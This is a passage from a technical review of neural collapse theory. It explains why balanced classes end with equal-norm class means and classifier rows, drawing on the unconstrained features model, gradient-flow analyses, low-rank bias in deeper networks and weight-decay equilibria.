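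Many newer experiments can't fill these gaps because they report NC2 as a single number. *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* uses the measures of Zhu and colleagues, whose NC2 combines norms and angles. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) repeats each experiment five times, with modified ResNet18 and ResNet50 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it also uses one distance for the whole arrangement of class means. Its target is a set of perpendicular class means, which form a simplex ETF once centred if their lengths are equal. *Guiding Neural Collapse* (2024) acknowledges that its NC2 and NC3 measures, which use normalised matrices, don't clearly show whether the classifier and the class means are equinorm.

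Zhao and colleagues report a final NC2 of 0.29 for a ResNet9 trained with SGD on FashionMNIST, which has ten classes. We can't tell from this value alone whether the remaining error is in the norms or the angles. For comparison, the Gram-matrix measure is 0.34 if one centred mean has length zero and the other nine form a perfect simplex, but it can also be 0.34 if all ten means have equal length and the angles between them are uneven.

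## Why are equal norms the cheapest solution for cross-entropy?

In a simplified model of a classifier with balanced classes, cross-entropy provably reaches its minimum only when all class norms are equal. Longer vectors give a class wider margins, but widening a margin lowers the loss less when the margin is already wide. If the total squared length is fixed, the loss is therefore lowest when the classes split it equally.

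### The unconstrained features model

In a real network, the features depend on millions of weights in a complicated way. The unconstrained features model drops this dependence. It treats the feature vector of every training example as a free variable, which can take any value, and optimises these vectors together with the classifier. For C classes with n examples each, let h_{c,i} be the feature of example i in class c. Zhu and colleagues minimise

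average cross-entropy + (λ_W/2) Σ ‖w_c‖² + (λ_H/2) Σ ‖h_{c,i}‖² + (λ_b/2) Σ b_c²

The constants λ set the strength of the penalties, which stand in for weight decay. Without the penalties there would be no optimum, because larger scores would always lower the loss. The penalties depend only on total squared lengths, so they allow one class to have long vectors and another short ones.

The example below has four classes with one data point each, no biases, and features equal to the classifier rows. Its three arrangements all have a total squared length of 12, so they have the same penalty.

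| Arrangement | Lengths | Margins over the three rivals | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular tetrahedron (simplex ETF) | 1.73 for all | 4, 4, 4 | 0.053 |
| Square | 1.73 for all | 3, 3, 6 | 0.097 |
| Square stretched along one diagonal | 2 for two classes, 1.41 for the others | 4, 4, 8 for long classes; 2, 2, 4 for short ones | 0.145 |

The average margin is 4 in every row, but the loss rises as the margins become less even.

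### Proof that a balanced optimum has equal norms

Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the objective and then determine which solutions attain it. The proof here uses the same inequalities in a slightly different order.

Start with a single example, and let a be its average margin over the C − 1 rival classes. The exponential function is convex, so the average of exp(−margin) is at least exp(−a). This gives

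loss ≥ φ(a), where φ(a) = log(1 + (C − 1) exp(−a))

The two sides are equal only if the example has the same margin over every rival. The square fails this condition.

The next step is to average the loss over all the examples. Because φ is also convex, falling steeply at first and then flattening out, the average loss is at least φ(A), where A is the average margin over all examples and rivals. The two can be equal only if every example has the same average margin. With ten classes, for instance, the loss is 0.059 if all margins are 5, but 0.087 if half the examples have margins of 4 and half have margins of 6.

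The average margin can't grow without longer vectors. With w̄ for the average row and b̄ for the average bias, the average margin of one example is

(C/(C − 1)) · ((w_c − w̄) · h_{c,i} + b_c − b̄)

When the classes have equal sizes, the bias terms cancel in the average over all examples. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

A ≤ ‖W‖ ‖H‖ / ((C − 1)√n)

where ‖W‖² and ‖H‖² are the total squared lengths of the rows and the features. Equality requires that the rows sum to zero and that every feature is the same positive multiple t of its class's row, h_{c,i} = t w_c.

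Finally, let P be the combined penalty on rows and features. It is at least √(λ_W λ_H) ‖W‖ ‖H‖, and it equals this when the rows and the features contribute the same amount. Putting the inequalities together gives

objective ≥ φ(P / ((C − 1)√(n λ_W λ_H))) + P

The right-hand side depends only on P, so its minimum is a lower bound on the whole objective. A simplex ETF of the right size attains this bound if the feature dimension is at least the number of classes. Every optimum must therefore satisfy all the equality conditions.

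Those conditions determine the norms. Since the rows sum to zero and h_{c,i} = t w_c, the average margin of class c is C/(C − 1) times t‖w_c‖² + b_c − b̄. This must be the same for all classes, so for any two classes c and k

t‖w_c‖² + b_c = t‖w_k‖² + b_k

On its own, this would allow a class to make up for a short row with a large bias. But the margin of class c over class k must also equal the margin of class k over class c, which gives

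t‖w_c‖² + 2b_c = t‖w_k‖² + 2b_k

Both equations can hold only if b_c = b_k, and then ‖w_c‖ = ‖w_k‖. Equal margins also make all the dot products between different rows equal, so the rows form a simplex ETF. The features are multiples of the rows, so their global mean is zero and the centred class means have equal lengths too. The only exception is when the penalties are so heavy that every vector is zero at the optimum.

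### Can gradient descent get stuck at unequal norms?

The proof identifies the optimum but doesn't show that training can reach it. Gradient descent can also stall at other critical points, where the gradient is zero, and some of these have very unequal norms. For example, with four classes and light penalties, there is a critical point where two classes have opposite vectors and the other two have vectors of length zero.

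Zhu and colleagues proved that if the features have more coordinates than there are classes, every critical point is either a global optimum or a strict saddle, a point from which the objective curves downwards in at least one direction. The objective therefore has no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck.

The proof works with the matrix of scores Z = WH, leaving the biases aside. The smallest penalty on W and H that gives a particular Z is √(λ_W λ_H) times the sum of the singular values of Z. Both this sum and the cross-entropy are convex functions of Z, so any local minimum over Z is global. Let G be the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to Z at a critical point of the original problem in W and H. If the largest singular value of G is at most √(λ_W λ_H), that critical point also solves the convex problem and is a global optimum.

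If it is larger, certain small additions to the rows and features lower the cross-entropy by more than they raise the penalty. These additions lie along a direction in feature space that is perpendicular to every row and, at a critical point, to every feature as well. Such a direction exists because the features have more coordinates than there are classes.

Gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes strict saddles, so in this model it ends with equal norms. But the theorem does not bound how long this takes, and a run can spend a long time near a saddle.

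### Caps on the average norm

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, reached the same optimum from a slightly different model. They also treat the features as free, but they leave out the biases and replace the penalties with two caps:

(1/C) Σ_c ‖w_c‖² ≤ E_W and (1/C) Σ_c (1/n) Σ_i ‖h_{c,i}‖² ≤ E_H

Both caps apply to averages, so if E_W is 1, half the rows could have a squared length of 1.5 and the other half 0.5. But Fang and colleagues proved that with balanced classes and cross-entropy, every global optimum is a simplex ETF with equal norms. The argument above also explains this result, because the caps limit the average margin to (C/(C − 1))√(E_W E_H), and only a collapsed solution achieves the lowest loss possible at that margin.

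Fang and colleagues contrast their layer-peeled model with others from the same period that limit the norm of each class separately. In those models, norms are equal as soon as every class reaches its limit, so the result comes largely from the assumption, whereas in the layer-peeled model it has to come from the loss.

The result depends on measuring features by their squared length. Fang and colleagues also proved that, for three or more classes, full collapse fails if the feature cap uses the sum of the q-th powers of the coordinates for any q other than 2. The theorem concerns collapse as a whole, so it doesn't establish that the norms in particular become unequal. Fang and colleagues take it as indirect support for using squared length, since real networks do collapse, but this reasoning starts from the collapse that the model is meant to explain. An independent argument would have to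 show that the penalty a real network incurs for producing a feature is roughly proportional to the feature's squared length.

### Real features are not free variables

In a real network, the same weights compute the features of every image, so a training step that lengthens one feature also changes others. Weight decay also penalises the weights, not the features. If lengthening the features of cats takes twice as much squared weight as lengthening those of lorries, the penalty doesn't depend only on total squared feature length, and the proof no longer gives equal norms.

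Zhu and colleagues offer two replies. First, networks with far more parameters than they need can produce almost any features. They collapse even when trained on random labels, so collapse doesn't rely on natural similarities between images of one class. Second, weight decay limits the features indirectly, because small weights can't turn bounded inputs into very long features. These replies make the model plausible, but they don't show that features of equal length carry the same weight-decay penalty for every class, since a network that can produce any arrangement may still need a much larger penalty for some than for others.

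Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, answer the objection by keeping the data and all the layers in the analysis. They study networks that end in at least two linear layers and are trained on squared error with weight decay. They prove that gradient descent leads to NC1, the collapse of features to their class means. The proof requires a first layer with at least as many units as there are training examples, later layers that do not widen, smooth activation functions, and initial weights that satisfy a technical inequality.

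In their proof, the training error falls first. Weight decay then slowly balances the linear layers, so that neighbouring layers have the same singular values and use the same directions. After that, the features vary almost only in directions that the last layer uses. Variation within a class would therefore change the scores and add to the training error, so little of it can remain.

Equal norms need stronger assumptions. Jacot and colleagues measure NC2 by the condition number of the matrix of class means, which is the matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest. If the condition number is 1.5, no class mean can be more than 1.5 times as long as another, and the same limit applies after centring. A condition number of 1 therefore implies equal norms.

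Adding balanced linear layers pushes the last layer's condition number towards 1. If the whole linear part has a condition number of 10, the last layer's is about 3.2 (√10) with two balanced layers, 1.6 with five and 1.26 with ten. When the training error is small, the class means have nearly the same condition number as the last layer. This argument works only if the condition number of the whole linear part stays bounded as layers are added. Jacot and colleagues prove such bounds for solutions close to a global optimum, and for solutions that fit the data and remain stable at large learning rates.

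In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, NC2 in the last layer improves as the linear part gets deeper, as the theory predicts. But most classifiers end in a single linear layer. The theory and experiments also both use squared error, so this work doesn't establish even NC1 for cross-entropy, let alone equal norms.

In *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) cover both cross-entropy and squared error. In their networks, each block adds a change to the features it receives, and LayerNorm shifts and rescales every feature vector so that its coordinates have mean zero and its length is √p, where p is the number of coordinates. They prove that as the number of blocks grows, the global optima of the full training problem approach those of an unconstrained features model. With balanced classes, the optima of that model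 are collapsed.

A deep enough network can put the features almost anywhere with little weight penalty, as a rough calculation shows. To move a feature a total distance D, each of L blocks can move it by D/L, using weights of about that size. The total squared weight is then about L · (D/L)² = D²/L, which goes to zero as L grows, so the main remaining penalty is on the last layer. If each block instead multiplies two weight matrices, each matrix needs weights of about √(D/L), and the total stays near 2D. For blocks of this kind, the theorem by Súkeník and colleagues requires the strength of weight decay to go to zero.

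LayerNorm, rather than the loss, makes all the feature lengths equal before centring. The theorem shows that the classifier rows also become equally long and the global mean goes to zero, so the centred class means have equal lengths too. This is the equal-norm condition for cross-entropy, but only for networks with LayerNorm before the classifier, which the standard VGG, ResNet and DenseNet designs lack. The theorem also describes global optima and doesn't show that gradient descent reaches them, though collapse does become more pronounced in deeper networks in experiments by Súkeník and colleagues.

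### Deeper models can favour fewer dimensions

The unconstrained features model keeps only the network's last layer, and keeping more layers can change the optimum. Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert showed in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias* (2024) that with several ReLU layers and squared error, the collapsed solution is generally not optimal. Garrod and Keating extended this result to cross-entropy in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (2024).

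In their model, free features pass through L weight matrices, and each matrix has a squared penalty of strength λ, as do the features. Without activation functions between the matrices, the cheapest way to produce scores with singular values s_1, s_2, … costs

(L + 1) · (λ/2) · Σ s_i^(2/(L+1))

For L = 1, the penalty is the sum of singular values in the proof by Zhu and colleagues. As L grows, the exponent goes to zero, so every nonzero singular value adds nearly the same amount to the penalty, whatever its size. The penalty is then close to a count of the dimensions the scores occupy, which puts a simplex ETF at a disadvantage because it needs C − 1 dimensions.

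For an even number of classes, Garrod and Keating compare it with an arrangement that groups the classes in pairs. Each pair has its own axis, with one class at each end, so the arrangement needs only C/2 dimensions. With four classes, this arrangement is the square from the table above. The table below compares the two arrangements for ten classes when their smallest margins are equal, leaving out a factor common to both penalties.

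| Weight matrices after the free features | Penalty for the simplex ETF | Penalty for the paired arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.1 |

With two or more matrices, the paired arrangement has a smaller regularization penalty. It also fits the data slightly better, because each class's margin over its partner is twice the smallest margin. Garrod and Keating proved that the collapsed solution can't be the global optimum with two matrices and at least six classes, or with three or more matrices and at least four classes. With ReLU between the layers, they proved the same for at least ten classes and five matrices, under a technical assumption about the global mean.

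This objection weakens the case for equal norms less than the case for collapse as a whole. In the paired arrangement, all class means have the same length and sum to zero, and only the angles differ from those of a simplex ETF. However, the proof doesn't establish equal norms for very deep models with weak penalties, where the optimal scores are close to a matrix of rank two or less. Ten class means spaced evenly around a circle would have equal norms after centring, but unevenly spaced ones generally would not.

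Garrod and Keating also found low-rank solutions in networks trained on real images. They attached several fully connected layers to a ResNet-20 and applied the model's penalties to the features and the added weights. The final scores had only four singular values above 0.000001 on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, whereas a ten-class simplex has nine. Ordinary weight decay also gave a low-rank solution on CIFAR-10. That run used a weight decay of 0.01, 20 times the value in the 2020 experiments on the same dataset, and the added layers were only 64 units wide.

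The theorem for deep residual networks is consistent with these results. In a plain stack, every weight matrix has to pass on every dimension that the scores use, so each dimension adds to the penalty at every layer. A residual block passes its input on unchanged even if its weights are zero, so depth doesn't add the same penalty.

### Why training still finds the collapsed solution

If low-rank solutions have a lower loss, training should find them more often than it seems to. Garrod and Keating give several reasons why it may not. One is that, with weak penalties, some collapsed solutions in the deep linear model are critical points from which no direction curves downwards. These are either local minima or very flat saddles, and gradient descent can settle at both. In the model with one weight matrix, every critical point other than the optimum does have a direction that curves downwards.

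Weak penalties also make the advantage of low-rank solutions small, because the total loss of both low-rank and collapsed solutions goes to zero as λ does. Many different settings of the weights produce the same scores, and the dimension of this set grows faster with width for the collapsed solution than for a low-rank one. For ten classes and the paired arrangement, the ratio of the first dimension to the second starts below 1 and approaches 9/5 as the layers widen. In simulations of the deep linear model, with ten runs per setting, collapse was rare in narrow networks and became more common as width increased or the penalty weakened.

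The width argument is only a heuristic. Training doesn't have to reach a larger set of solutions more often, and Garrod and Keating still saw low-rank solutions when the collapsed set had the higher dimension. They expect that explaining training with very weak penalties will require following gradient descent from its starting point, since the scale of the initial weights may determine which solution it approaches.

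## Why do norm differences shrink while the norms themselves grow?

Without weight decay, cross-entropy has no finite minimum, so equal norms can only come from the path gradient descent takes. All norms grow without limit along that path, but a class with short vectors has smaller margins and larger errors, so its vectors grow faster and catch up. This mechanism is easy to follow in simplified models, but in a network whose classes share weights, it equalises margins, which doesn't always equalise norms.

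### How fast do the norms grow?

For a linear classifier on fixed features, a short argument by Soudry and colleagues gives the speed of growth. Late in training, an example with margin m contributes a gradient of about e^(−m), so the examples with the smallest margins dominate. An example with margin 10 contributes about 150 times as much as one with margin 15. The smallest margin, g, is proportional to the size of the weights once their direction has settled. In suitable units of time, dg/dt = e^(−g), so both g and the size of the weights grow like log t.

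With several classes and almost any separable dataset, the row of class c at step t is

w_c(t) = ŵ_c log t + ρ_c(t)

The rows ŵ_c form the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest total squared length among those that give every example a margin of at least 1 over every other class. The remainder ρ_c stays bounded but doesn't have to vanish. The gap between the direction of the weights and the maximum-margin direction therefore shrinks only like 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. This result applies to plain gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues found that the Adam optimiser ended in a different direction on a small dataset, and *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) derives Adam's implicit bias for several classes.

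In the CIFAR-10 network that Soudry and colleagues trained, the norm of the last layer was 13.6 at epoch 50, 20.3 at epoch 400 and 27.5 at epoch 4,000. It grew by about 2.2 per doubling of training time over both intervals, which is consistent with logarithmic growth.

Norms grow more slowly when the features and classifier train together. The scores are products of the two, so if both have length r, the margins grow like r². When the margins are about log t after t steps, the lengths are only about √(log t), which rises from 2.6 to 3.7 between steps 1,000 and 1,000,000.

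Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved a more general result for networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the scores by c^L, such as ReLU networks with L layers and no biases. Once the training loss falls below a threshold that guarantees perfect accuracy, the norm of all the weights grows like (log t)^(1/L), and the loss falls like 1/(t (log t)^(2 − 2/L)). A linear classifier on fixed features has L = 1, and the unconstrained features model has L = 2. In a deeper network, the features are the product of L − 1 layers, so they should grow roughly like (log t)^((L−1)/L), faster than the classifier rows.

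### Why do short classes catch up?

If a feature h of class y is free to move, gradient descent with very small steps changes it at the rate

dh/dt = Σ p_k (w_y − w_k), where the sum runs over all rival classes k ≠ y

Each term pushes the feature away from a rival's row and towards the correct one, weighted by the probability p_k that the network wrongly assigns to that rival. Taking the dot product with h gives the growth of the squared length. Without biases, it is

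d‖h‖²/dt = 2 Σ p_k · (margin over class k)

The table evaluates this formula for ten classes when the example has the same margin over every rival.

| Margin over every rival | Probability given to wrong classes | Growth rate of ‖h‖² |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.96 | −1.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2.1 | 0.52 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 0.057 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.008 |

A misclassified example's feature gets shorter, because lengthening it would make the error worse. Feature length grows fastest at a margin of about 2.1 (5.4 with 1,000 classes), and the growth rate falls almost exponentially as the margin increases further. In the terminal phase most examples have margins above this value, so among them, those with smaller margins gain length faster.

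The same errors also change the classifier rows. Each row moves towards the features of examples in its own class, in proportion to how far their predicted probability for that class is below 1. It also moves away from the features of examples in other classes when the model assigns them some probability of being in its class.

Now suppose that the rows and class means already point in simplex directions, and that each row is as long as its class mean. A class with short vectors then has small margins, large errors and fast growth. Let q be the squared norm of a class, measured in units of margin. A minimal equation for this feedback is

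dq/dt = e^(−q), with the solution q = log(t + e^(q₀))

where q₀ is the starting value. At first, a class with q = 2 grows e² ≈ 7.4 times as fast as one with q = 4. The last column of the next table gives the norm variation when half the classes start at each value.

| Time t | q, starting at 2 | q, starting at 4 | Gap | Norm variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 4.68 | 5.04 | 0.36 | 0.019 |
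| 1,000 | 6.92 | 6.96 | 0.05 | 0.0017 |

A norm that starts at 4 instead of 2 has a head start of e⁴ − e² ≈ 47 units of time. This head start stays constant, but its effect on the norm shrinks because the norm grows logarithmically.

### What does the toy equation leave out?

The formula for ‖h‖² contains the margin as well as the error, so dq/dt = q e^(−q) is a more accurate equation. The extra factor of q changes slowly compared with the exponential, and including it makes the gap shrink somewhat faster, to 0.16 at t = 100. It also gives a loss of about 1/(t log t), which matches Lyu and Li's rate for L = 2. The factor matters more early in training. While q is below 1, the class with the larger feature norm gains more squared norm per unit of time, so the absolute gap widens even as the ratio of the norms moves towards 1.

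The toy equation also treats each class separately. In the simplex arrangement, however, the margin of class c over class k is r_c² + r_c r_k/(C − 1), where r_c and r_k are the lengths of the two classes' vectors, so it depends on both lengths. With many classes, this coupling is weak if the directions stay fixed. In real training, the directions and lengths change at the same time, and a class's margins can increase because its vector turns away from the others rather than because it gets longer.

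The toy model gives every class the same speed, but in a network with shared weights, the same error may lengthen one class's features more than another's. If one class follows dq/dt = 2e^(−q) and another follows dq/dt = e^(−q), the gap between their q values settles at log 2 ≈ 0.69 instead of going to zero. The norms still become equal in the limit because q keeps growing, but they converge very slowly. With half the classes at each speed, the norm variation is about 0.024 at t = 1,000 and falls to about 0.012 by t = 1,000,000.

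### What has theory proved about the full model?

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, studied the unconstrained features model without penalties or biases. They followed gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and divided the rows and features by their combined norm so that only the direction remained. If the loss, summed over all examples, ever falls below log 2, every limit of this direction is a critical point of the following problem:

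minimise ½‖W‖² + ½‖H‖², with every margin at least 1

A critical point here is one that satisfies the KKT conditions, the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum. The log 2 threshold guarantees that the model classifies every example correctly, so no class can have vectors of length zero, because such a class would have no margin.

Ji and colleagues also proved that the global minimum of this problem is full collapse with equal norms. With n examples per class, the smallest margin in the dataset can't exceed

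(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²) / (2(C − 1)√n)

and only collapsed solutions in which W and H have the same norm reach this bound. Unequal class norms therefore waste some of the total squared length, as they do in the penalised model.

But the theorem guarantees only a critical point, which may not be the global minimum. Ji and colleagues give an example with four classes. The rows of the weight matrix are (1, −1, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, −1) and (0, 0, −1, 1), and the features equal the rows. These vectors form a square. The gradient points along the current weights, so gradient flow that starts there enlarges the square forever without changing its shape. The norms are equal and only the angles are wrong, but the theorem doesn't exclude critical points with unequal norms.

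Ji and colleagues showed that some small change lowers the loss, without increasing the total squared length, from every arrangement other than the optimum. They expect the random noise in stochastic gradient descent to push training away from these suboptimal arrangements, which is plausible but doesn't prove convergence. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) points out that the gradient shrinks exponentially as the scores grow, so a run can stay near a suboptimal arrangement for an arbitrarily long time.

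The same paper contains the first proof that cross-entropy training without penalties reaches collapse with more than two classes. The proof requires the number of classes to be a power of two and a specific starting point built from a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of +1s and −1s with perpendicular rows. From this starting point, the directions in the singular value decomposition of the scores stay fixed and only the singular values change. Garrod and colleagues proved that the ratios between these values all approach 1, which gives a simplex ETF. Progress toward collapse isn't always steady, however. When there are eight classes and four singular values start at 1 and three at 0.001, one common measure of distance from collapse dips briefly and then rises for the rest of the plotted run, although it must eventually fall to zero.

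This proof doesn't explain how unequal norms become equal, because its classes have equal norms throughout training. Every entry of a Hadamard matrix has the same absolute value, so each singular direction contributes equally to every class's norm. The theorem does show how incorrect angles become correct.

Garrod and colleagues' analysis of random starts is more directly relevant to norms. When the initial weights are very small, the first phase of training removes the random vectors' average and amplifies what remains almost uniformly. In a wide model, random vectors have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular, so the scores approach a simplex before the exponential feedback begins. Much of the equality in this model therefore comes from the width and the random start.

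### Why is convergence so slow?

In the unconstrained features model, gradient flow also preserves a balance between classifier and features. Let E be the matrix of errors, meaning the correct labels minus the predicted probabilities. The two parts of the model change according to

dW/dt = E Hᵀ and dH/dt = Wᵀ E

By these equations, WᵀW and HHᵀ change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant, and so does ‖W‖² − ‖H‖². If the two squared norms start at 10 and 4 and later reach 106 and 100, their ratio drops from 2.5 to 1.06. In a collapsed solution with n examples per class, each row of W is √n times as long as an individual feature, or about 71 times for 5,000 examples. The total squared norms still match because ‖H‖² sums over n features per class.

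The constant difference helps explain why norms converge slowly. An imbalance left over from the start of training can increase the squared norms of some rows and decrease those of others by a fixed amount. The squared norms grow like log t, so the relative effect fades only like 1/log t. When Ji and colleagues simulated the model with five classes and 20 feature coordinates for 100,000 steps, the norm variations of class means and rows both fell roughly like 1/log t, as did their measures of angles and within-class variation. They also trained real networks without weight decay, and in some of these the row variation stayed low without falling further.

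Extra linear layers can change which solution training approaches, as well as how fast it does so. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026), Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis proved that the advantage of low-rank arrangements in deeper models doesn't depend on weight penalties. For the same numbers of layers and classes as in the penalised linear model, full collapse is only a local optimum of the margin problem. Larger singular values also grow faster early in training, which favours fewer dimensions, although a wide model with random initial weights tends to favour more.

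This again affects the angles more than the norms. In the limit of many layers, the best arrangement places the class means evenly around a circle, so they all have the same length. However, the theorem covers only arrangements with equal norms, so it isn't evidence that depth produces them. The simulations are more informative because they don't impose equal norms. Whenever a very deep model ended in two dimensions, its class means formed a regular polygon.

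### What if new examples keep arriving?

The log t and 1/t laws apply to a fixed training set that the network can separate. Growth is different when every step uses fresh examples, because some of them always lie very close to a class boundary. In *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (2026), Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow found that the test loss falls like t^(−1/3) when a one-layer softmax classifier learns from an endless stream of random inputs labelled by another classifier. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) obtains the same exponent for a one-layer model that learns to match sharply peaked probabilities.

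A rough calculation gives this exponent. If the weights have scale g, only inputs within about 1/g of a boundary still have a substantial loss. These inputs make up about 1/g of the data, so the average loss is about 1/g and its slope with respect to g is about −1/g². Then dg/dt is about 1/g², so g grows like t^(1/3), much faster than log t.

Neither paper studies differences between class norms. But if each class followed this equation separately, an initial difference would still shrink. Classes that begin at g = 2 and g = 4 would reach 14.44 and 14.52 at t = 1,000. Differences can therefore shrink without the exponential, as long as growth slows with size.

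### Do shared weights still equalise norms?

*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* answers this question for a small but real network, with one hidden ReLU layer, trained with cross-entropy from small initial weights. Its result counts against equal norms. The theorem assumes that any two inputs have a positive dot product if they are from the same class and a negative one if they are from different classes, along with further conditions on the data and initialization.

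For each class c, let u_c be the unit direction that makes the smallest projection of the class's inputs as large as possible, and let γ_c be that smallest projection. In the limit of training, with the overall scale divided out, the feature of an input x from class c has length

s_c (u_c · x), where s_c is proportional to 1/√γ_c

All features of a class point in one direction, and different classes have perpendicular directions. The part of the classifier that acts on class c's features also has a scale proportional to s_c. The smallest margin in class c is therefore proportional to s_c² γ_c, which is the same for every class, so the feedback equalises the smallest margins.

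The norms can still differ. Suppose there are four classes, all inputs within a class have the same projection, and γ is 1 for two classes and 4 for the other two. The class means then have lengths in the ratio 1 to 2. Centring reduces the contrast, but the norm variation is still 0.21. Longer training doesn't remove this variation, because the formula already describes the limit. The classes with larger inputs get longer features, and a smaller classifier scale compensates.

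The result has limited reach because real images rarely satisfy the condition on dot products exactly, and a deep network can rescale its inputs in earlier layers. But it shows that cross-entropy training can separate balanced classes without equalising the class norms. The unconstrained features model does not predict this outcome because it makes every feature equally easy to lengthen.

### Why do hard examples have shorter features?

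*Angular Visual Hardness* (2019) reports that feature norms kept rising during training, but more slowly for hard examples than for easy ones. The feedback seems to imply the opposite, that hard examples should gain length fastest because they have small margins. The paper's explanation is that the feature of an easy example soon points in the right direction, and lengthening it is then the simplest way to lower the loss, while the feature of a hard example first has to change direction.

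The growth formula is consistent with this. While an example is misclassified, its margin over at least one likely rival is negative, and that rival's term in the formula shortens the feature. Even with a small positive margin, such as 0.5 over each of nine rivals, the feature grows more slowly than at a margin of 2.1. Easy examples may therefore have passed through the range of fast growth long before hard ones reach it.

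If features were free variables, the hard examples would catch up in feature length, for the same reason that short classes do. In the two-layer ReLU network, they never fully catch up, because feature length within a class is proportional to the projection u_c · x. An input with a third of another's projection still has a feature a third as long in the limit. The inputs with the smallest projections also have the smallest margins.

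Trained networks show some evidence of this pattern. *Exploiting Web Images for Fine-Grained Visual Recognition* (2021) cites a finding by Ranjan and colleagues that hard examples, especially blurry images, tend to have shorter features. This finding is a correlation and concerns the lengths of single, uncentred features. Blur may also shorten a feature just because the image contains less detail for the network to respond to.

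Differences in feature norm between examples can carry over to class norms. Suppose all features of a class point the same way, and features have length 5 for easy examples and 2 for hard ones. A class with 20% hard examples then has a mean of length 4.4, while a class with none has a mean of length 5. This can happen even when classes are the same size, because some can contain more hard examples than others.

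## What sets the average size of the features?

Under cross-entropy, the feature vectors would grow forever without weight decay. With it, they settle at the length where further growth would add as much to the penalty as it removes from the loss. This length depends only logarithmically on the strength of the decay. Under squared error, weak decay hardly affects the scores because the targets already limit them. In both cases, the average length can be stable while the class norms still differ.

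### Where does the growth stop?

Take the unconstrained features model and suppose that it has already collapsed. The classifier row and the class mean of class c both equal r times a unit vector u_c, and these unit vectors form a simplex ETF. The correct class then scores r² and every other class scores −r²/(C − 1), so every margin is

m = (C/(C − 1)) r²

With a penalty of strength λ on both vectors, the objective for one class is

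log(1 + (C − 1) e^(−m)) + λr²

Now increase r² slightly. The penalty rises at the rate λ, and the loss falls at the rate C/(C − 1) times the total probability given to the wrong classes. The two rates balance when that probability equals λ(C − 1)/C. Solving for r² gives

r² = ((C − 1)/C) · log((C − λ(C − 1))/λ)

The table evaluates this for ten classes. The last column shows the corresponding length under squared error, derived below.

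| λ | Margin | Probability given to wrong classes | r, cross-entropy | r, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.09 | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| 0.001 | 9.2 | 0.0009 | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.0001 | 11.5 | 0.00009 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| 0.00001 | 13.8 | 0.000009 | 3.5 | 0.95 |

When λ is small, each tenfold reduction in λ adds about 2.3 to the margin. The length grows without limit as λ goes to zero, and Garrod and Keating prove that some collapsed solutions in deeper linear models diverge in the same way. As λ increases, r reaches zero at λ = 1, and under any stronger penalty the zero vector is the best choice for every class.

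With weaker decay, the norm also takes longer to level off. Adding decay to the toy equation for the squared norm q gives dq/dt = e^(−q) − λ. At first q grows like log t, as it does without decay, and it levels off near log(1/λ) after about 1/λ units of time. That is 1,000 units for λ = 0.001 and 100,000 for λ = 0.00001.

With n examples per class and separate penalties λ_W on the rows and λ_H on the features, the same formula holds if λ is replaced by

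c = C√(n λ_W λ_H)

and r² by the product of row length and feature length. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, use the fact that the scores depend on the two penalties only through their product. The ratio of the penalties determines how the product splits, because Zhu and colleagues show that each feature is √(λ_W/(nλ_H)) times as long as its row.

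For example, Zhu and colleagues trained one network with λ_W = 0.01 and λ_H = 0.00001. With CIFAR-10's 5,000 images per class, the model predicts rows of length 2.7 and centred class means of length 1.2. So cross-entropy doesn't always produce long features, even at equilibrium.

### Why does squared error give a fixed scale?

Under squared error, pushing the scores past their targets of 1 and 0 increases the loss. In the same symmetric arrangement, Rupa minimises

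(r² − 1)² + r⁴/(C − 1) + λr²

which gives r² = ((C − 1)/C)(1 − λ/2). With ten classes and a small λ, r is about √0.9, or 0.95. Raising λ from 0.00001 to 0.0001 changes it by less than 0.005%.

This calculation leaves out the biases, so the wrong classes score about −0.1 instead of 0. Tirer and Bruna (2022), in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, find the exact optimum. If the biases are trained without a penalty, each one equals 1/C and the features form a simplex ETF. Without biases, the class means are perpendicular and form a simplex ETF only after centring. In both cases the features have equal norms, and they are all zero when c, the combined penalty defined above, exceeds 1.

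Their formulas also show that the targets fix only the product of row length and feature length. The ratio of the penalties again determines the split, and the squared length of a feature is proportional to √(λ_W/(nλ_H)). Rupa's value of 0.95 assumes equal penalties and one feature vector per class. With n = 6,000 examples per class, roughly as in MNIST, equal penalties would give features only about 0.1 long. The agreement between 0.95 and the measured 1.05 therefore only weakly supports the explanation.

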